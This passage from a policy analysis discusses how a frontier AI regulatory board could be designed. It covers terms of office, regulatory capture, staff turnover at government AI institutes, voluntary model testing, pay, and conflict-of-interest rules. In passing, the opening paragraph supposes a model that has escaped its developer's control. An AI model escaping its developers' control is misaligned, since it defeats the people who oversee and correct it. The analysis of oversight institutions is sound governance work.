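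Under Sunstein's design, the commission could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats even if it did not license models, probably with review by the courts. The commission might also have to report on the risks of AI within 90 days of its creation. Unlike licensing, which makes developers wait for approval, emergency powers depend on the regulator noticing a danger. They would let the commission act quickly once a danger appeared, but that may be too late if a model has already escaped its developer's control.

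Some people want AI development to slow down and might see a slow regulator as an advantage. Baird notes that the leaders of the major frontier developers have called for a slowdown. But a general delay would be poorly targeted if it held up harmless systems as long as dangerous ones, and it would not affect all companies equally. Applicants pay the NRC by the hour for much of its review, and the richest developers could most easily afford a similar system for AI. Stigler listed control over the entry of rivals among the main benefits an industry seeks from regulation. A slow licensing board could thus serve the largest developers even if none of its members deliberately favoured them.

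The nuclear precedent is not reassuring about capture either. As a presidential candidate in 2007, Barack Obama described the NRC as a captive of the industries it regulates. Other critics accuse it of burying the same industry in needless rules. Both could be partly true, since a regulator may be demanding towards newcomers and comfortable with companies it has known for years. But these are accusations rather than measurements, and they cannot show whether the NRC would have done better or worse with longer terms or a ban on reappointment.

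The NRC's origins may be more useful to designers of an AI regulator than its commissioners' terms. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished that commission in 1974 and gave the safety work to the NRC, largely because those roles conflicted. Several of the 2026 proposals would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business grow. Even an honest director with a short term and no ties to any developer would answer to a secretary whose job is to help those companies succeed.

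## Government AI institutes, scarce expertise and the pace of change

The bodies closest to a frontier AI regulator so far are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US centre that the Obernolte-Trahan draft would put in charge of AI safety rules, and the European Commission's AI Office. None of them has a voting board, and no law sets a term of office for the person in charge, so they provide no evidence on whether staggered terms work. But they have had to recruit people who understand frontier models, often from the developers, and an AI board would compete for the same people.

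### Who runs the institutes

The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after a year in which she reached agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). NIST, the centre's parent body, also had no permanent head at the time (Fortune, 2025).

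In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, for a government AI post. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, says officials were worried about his time at Anthropic. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked somebody else.

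His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). The head of NIST became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

At least three directors therefore left within two and a half years of Kelly's appointment. That is about 1.2 a year, faster even than the turnover of governors at Argentina's central bank. The comparison is a little unfair, because the centre is new and the presidency changed hands in its second year. Still, directors who leave this quickly can't finish much, and a developer has no time to build the lasting relationship with them that worried Tirole.

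A fixed term with for-cause protection would have made Burns much harder to remove, but it would also have protected an official who had worked for two of the companies he was supposed to test. However, the reported objection was to Anthropic in particular, a company the administration was already in dispute with. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February after it refused to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Removing an official for links to a disfavoured company looks more like political control than a precaution against capture.

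Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan for three senior officials at the centre to report to the president's science and cyber directors. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the centre might alter or tone down its findings in deference to the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, so outsiders have less evidence for judging whether it is lenient.

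Britain's changes have been gentler, and most of the people involved have stayed in or near government. Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, is to lead an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, who previously worked at OpenAI, gave up her full-time posts in September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced she would stay on as vice-chair and an adviser to the taskforce. By late November AISI had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

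The AI Office's first head, Lucilla Sioli, was a career Commission official. Like the French regulators who can return to the *grands corps*, such an official doesn't need a developer's goodwill to find the next job.

### Testing models with the developers' consent

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it relies on developers' goodwill and that this arrangement has been under threat. In October 2025 a parliamentary question asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. The government answered that AISI is a research body and that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). American testing is also voluntary (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

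An institute that can lose access to a company's AI systems has a reason not to annoy that company. This pressure resembles the fear of complaints in Leaver's model, except that the developer can also withhold its systems. Secure terms would do little to reduce the pressure, because losing access threatens the institute's work rather than anyone's job.

There is no good evidence that AISI has softened its findings for this reason. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. This suggests competence but is only weak evidence of independence, since developers generally want to hear about vulnerabilities they can fix. Publicly finding that a developer should not release a model at all would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

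Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model and access to it for evaluation, including to its source code, and can fine a company that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A legal right to such information and access would probably make a new AI board more independent than any change to its members' terms would.

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may sincerely want a competent tester, or may want approval that the public will believe. In either case, a centre that can't afford its own tests has to rely more on the developers' evidence.

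### Careers, pay and conflict-of-interest rules

The AI Security Institute advertises a technical staff of more than 100, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also mentions its priority access to leading models when it recruits, so if it lost that access, it might lose staff as well as information.

People have moved in the other direction too. Kelly now heads Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. She had earlier negotiated testing agreements with Anthropic and one of its rivals. Her move is a clear case of the revolving door but poor evidence of capture, because the rival reached the same kind of agreement and letting the government test a model is not much of a favour to the company.

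Advisers make similar moves. Tino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, co-led California's working group on frontier AI and then became a trustee of the trust that selects some of Anthropic's directors. He stepped down in 2026 to join the company, as Anthropic announced. Term limits on a board would not apply to advisers like him, though advisers can shape the rules the board enforces.

An official and a company can support the same policy because both think it is right, so their agreement alone doesn't show that the company influenced the official. Journalists often infer influence from such agreement. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes criticism of people with links to technology companies who join the government and pursue policies those companies want. It discusses Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser who worked on limits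 on chip exports to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep those limits. To distinguish influence from shared views, researchers would need cases where the official's own views conflicted with the company's interests.

Governments pay much less than AI developers. In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and the general US federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000. Developers have advertised research jobs at more than twice those amounts, not including shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has nevertheless recruited good people, so lower pay reduces the pool of candidates but doesn't rule out good hires.

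All three bodies rely mostly on general conflict-of-interest rules for public servants. Besides the one-year ban on contacting a former agency, US law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests. British civil servants may need approval for outside jobs for up to two years after leaving. EU officials must report new jobs for two years after leaving, and the most senior generally cannot lobby their old institution for one year. These rules restrict what people do for a new employer more than whom they work for, so a former AI official can often join a developer and advise it internally.

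Research on capture in AI policy is still limited. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and nine information management. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how often each kind of influence succeeds. Rules about terms would do little to limit any of the four, most of which can operate before a board exists.

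### How many people a board would need

A five-seat board whose members serve an average of *S* years needs 50/*S* new members every ten years. The table compares a strict ban on reappointment with a rule under which half of the members win a second full term, which is roughly the share of eligible US utility commissioners who served again.

| Length of term | New members per decade, single terms | New members per decade, half serve twice |
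|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 years | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 7 years | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| 10 years | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Resignations raise these figures. If members with single five-year terms left after four years on average, and each successor started a new full term, the board would need 12 or 13 people a decade instead of ten.

Bans on industry ties reduce the supply of qualified regulators. Suppose 300 people could judge a developer's safety evidence and would accept government pay. If 60% have worked for a developer in the past three years, a rule that excludes recent employees leaves 120. If half of those would refuse a post that barred them from the industry for two years afterwards, 60 remain. The loss might be smaller in practice, because people who have just left a developer are probably the keenest to go back, so the two bans would exclude some of the same candidates.

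A ban on reappointment shrinks the pool more slowly because it excludes only people who have already served. Under the ban, the board needs ten people a decade instead of six or seven.

On these invented numbers, all three bans together would still leave enough candidates, but the government would have less choice. It would be filling five seats from 60 people instead of 300, and some of the 60 would be unacceptable to the Senate or belong to the wrong party. Nobody seems to have counted how many candidates there really are. If the starting number were 50 instead of 300, the same bans would leave ten, and the board might struggle to fill its seats.

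Scarce expertise is a much bigger problem for hiring staff than for filling a board. An institute with 100 technical staff who stay for three years on average must hire about 333 people a decade, more than thirty times as many as a five-member board with single five-year terms. Scarcity is therefore a fairly weak objection to strict rules for board members, but a strong objection to applying the same rules to all their staff.

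### Few employers, large shareholdings

A commissioner who angers one electric utility can look for work at a law firm, a large industrial customer or a utility in another state. But only a handful of companies train frontier models in the United States. If there are five, a member who hopes to return to frontier research could offend a fifth of the possible employers with one decision. These companies would also deal with the board constantly, and in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, frequent dealings make it easier to sustain an unspoken bargain about future jobs.

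Rivalry between developers somewhat weakens a regulator's incentive to go easy on companies that might later hire them. A regulator who delays one company's model helps its competitors, which might be glad to hire that regulator. But rivalry would not help with a rule that raised costs for all developers, since every potential employer would oppose it.

Shares make a future job worth far more than its salary. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation in its initial public offering. At that valuation, one hundred-thousandth of the company is worth $14 million, or about 70 years of pay at the top of the general federal scale. Utilities can also offer shares, but regulation limits their profits, so their shares are unlikely to multiply in value.

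A cooling-off period costs a former AI regulator more than it costs a former utility commissioner. If a developer awards new recruits shares worth a set amount, and the share price doubles during a two-year wait, a regulator who had to wait gets half as many shares as one who joined immediately. This larger loss makes the wait a stronger safeguard but also a stronger deterrent to joining the board, which sharpens the trade-off that Che and Salant described. Law and Long found that the effect at utility commissions was small and faded, which is a reason not to expect too much from the safeguard.

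Shares can also influence people before they take office. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). An official who kept shares would stand to gain from a higher valuation, even without a job offer. The usual remedy is to make appointees sell, but employees who leave early lose their unvested shares, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

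According to Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Slashdot, Burns gave up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for a job at CAISI that lasted four days. Anyone thinking of making the same sacrifice now has to consider how long the job will last. A protected term would make the move less risky, apart from any effect on members' decisions. Where the Constitution rules out that protection, Congress could guarantee members' pay for the full term.

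Candidates can come from outside the developers, since universities, audit firms, the armed forces and other safety regulators all have people who know how to examine complicated systems. Fall's career was in government and academia, and his acting successor was a dean of engineering. Former developer staff can also qualify once enough time has passed since they left, and their number grows every year.

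But people outside the companies aren't always independent of them. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that large technology companies had funded more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace at four leading universities. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that Anthropic's allies back some of the groups that warn about AI's dangers. A rule covering only former employees would miss many such financial ties, although funding does not prove that anyone changed their conclusions. It would be better to have candidates disclose grants and donors as well as jobs.

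### A five-year term and the rate of progress

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise about 70 points during a five-year term and 42 during a three-year one. For comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points in November 2026.

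Progress may also be speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that continued, a member's five-year term would span as much progress as ten years at the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a regulator without its own access could not have checked the estimate.

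One inference is that terms should be short, so that new members keep bringing fresh knowledge. The opposite inference is that they should be long, because a member who needs a year to learn the job loses a third of a three-year term but only a fifth of a five-year term. A simple model can weigh the two against each other. Suppose a member contributes nothing for the first *L* years, and that a share *s* of the value of what they knew on appointment disappears each year. Over a term of *T* years, their average contribution is:

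average = 1 − *L*/*T* − *s*(*T*² − *L*²)/(2*T*)

The formula holds as long as some of the original knowledge is still useful when the term ends. The table uses a one-year learning period and gives the average contribution as a percentage of a fully trained and up-to-date member's.

| Length of term | 5% lost a year | 10% lost a year | 20% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 60% | 53% | 40% |
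| 5 years | 68% | 56% | 32% |
| 7 years | 69% | 51% | 23% |

In the last cell, the member's contribution stays at zero after the fifth year. The best term length is √(2*L*/*s* − *L*²), where *L* is the number of years the job takes to learn and *s* is the annual rate of loss. If the job takes one year to learn, the best term is 6.2 years at a 5% rate of loss, 4.4 years at 10% and 3 years at 20%. Doubling the rate from 10% to 20% shortens the best term by less than a third. If the job takes two years to learn and the rate is 10%, the best term is six years.

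The percentages are invented, but the pattern suggests that rapid progress is a weaker argument for short terms than it first appears. At a loss of 10% a year, three-year and five-year terms are almost equally good. The model also understates the value of long terms because it leaves out anything members learn about the technology in office. Much of what they need to know changes slowly, such as how to write a rule that survives in court or how to tell when a company is withholding information.

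Short terms refresh a board's knowledge only if the new members are up to date. Under a three-year separation rule like the one in Montana's draft bill, a former employee of an AI developer would join an AI board with first-hand knowledge 42 points behind the frontier on Epoch's index. A shorter wait, combined with a ban on taking part in decisions about the former employer, would preserve more of that knowledge, but the member's friendships at the company would also be more recent.

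Staggered terms help with both scarce expertise and the pace of change. A five-seat board with staggered five-year terms always has one member who joined within the past year and another who has served for at least four years. If all five terms started together, every member would be new in the first year, and by the fifth year every member would have joined at least four years earlier.

### Whether the experts should be members, staff or advisers

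Board members do not need to be able to test a model themselves. Judges decide patent cases without being engineers, and the NRC's commissioners rely on a large technical staff. An AI board could likewise get most of its technical knowledge from staff serving two or three years at a time, while members on longer terms judged the evidence and made decisions. This would let the board draw on hundreds of experts without giving any of them a vote.

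Members might not know when their staff had made a mistake or gone easy on a developer. Feinstein and Zaring expected inexperienced commissioners to rely on staff and lobbyists, and a commissioner who can't follow a technical dispute may do the same even after years in office. Staff on short appointments would also soon be looking for another job, often at the companies they were testing. Moving them between developers, as bank agencies do with examiners, would break up particular relationships but leave the incentive to go easy on a possible future employer.

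A mixed board looks more sensible than either extreme. One or two members with recent technical experience could question the staff's work, while the others brought experience of law, public administration or safety in other industries. But if the law reserved only one seat for a technical expert, the other four members might defer to that person on every difficult question, making the expert unusually valuable for a developer to win over. Two technical members with different backgrounds could at least disagree in front of their colleagues.

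Outside advisers are easier to recruit because they can keep their other work. Leung, for example, will advise the British government while holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. But outside work also makes conflicts of interest more likely. An adviser who sees confidential test results and also consults for a developer could do harm without ever voting, so restrictions on advisers' outside work matter more than term limits.

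### Rare harms and no price to measure

Unlike a utility commission, an AI board would not set prices that researchers could use to judge its performance. The worst harms it was meant to prevent might also not happen in most years, whether the board was good or bad.

Accident rates would be an impractical substitute. Suppose developers release 20 major models a year, and that 1% cause a serious accident under a strict board and 2% under a lenient one. To detect the difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 releases under each board, which would take more than two centuries in total.

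When harms are rare, a board member who approves a dangerous model may leave office before it causes an accident, whereas the developer of a safe model can complain the day after a member blocks it. Suppose that a dangerous model, once approved, has a 5% chance of causing an accident each year. A member who approves it on the first day of a five-year term has a 77% chance of leaving office before an accident, compared with 49% for a fourteen-year term. Leaver's argument that selective complaints make regulators generous should therefore apply at least as strongly to AI, and longer terms would make members somewhat more likely to be in office when their mistakes come to light. Her estimates of how much longer terms matter do not carry over to AI, because they describe rate reviews and electricity bills.

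The evidence on experience applies only partly to AI regulators. Fremeth and Holburn found that experienced utility commissioners were better at cutting rates, but utility accounts change far more slowly than AI models. Findings about careers and removals depend less on the field being regulated. Governments ignored legal protections for both central bank governors and telecommunications regulators, and many kinds of federal staff held down their own pay to keep later jobs open to them.

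Bank supervision is probably the best guide to measuring an AI board's leniency, because bank failures are also rare and damaging, and researchers have found ways to study supervisors without waiting for one. An AI regulator will have far fewer cases than the thousands of examinations that Beyhaghi and colleagues compared, but it could have two teams evaluate the same model separately and record where they disagree. Within a few years, the board could find out whether one team was regularly more lenient toward a particular developer, and could check whether that team had known the developer for longer.
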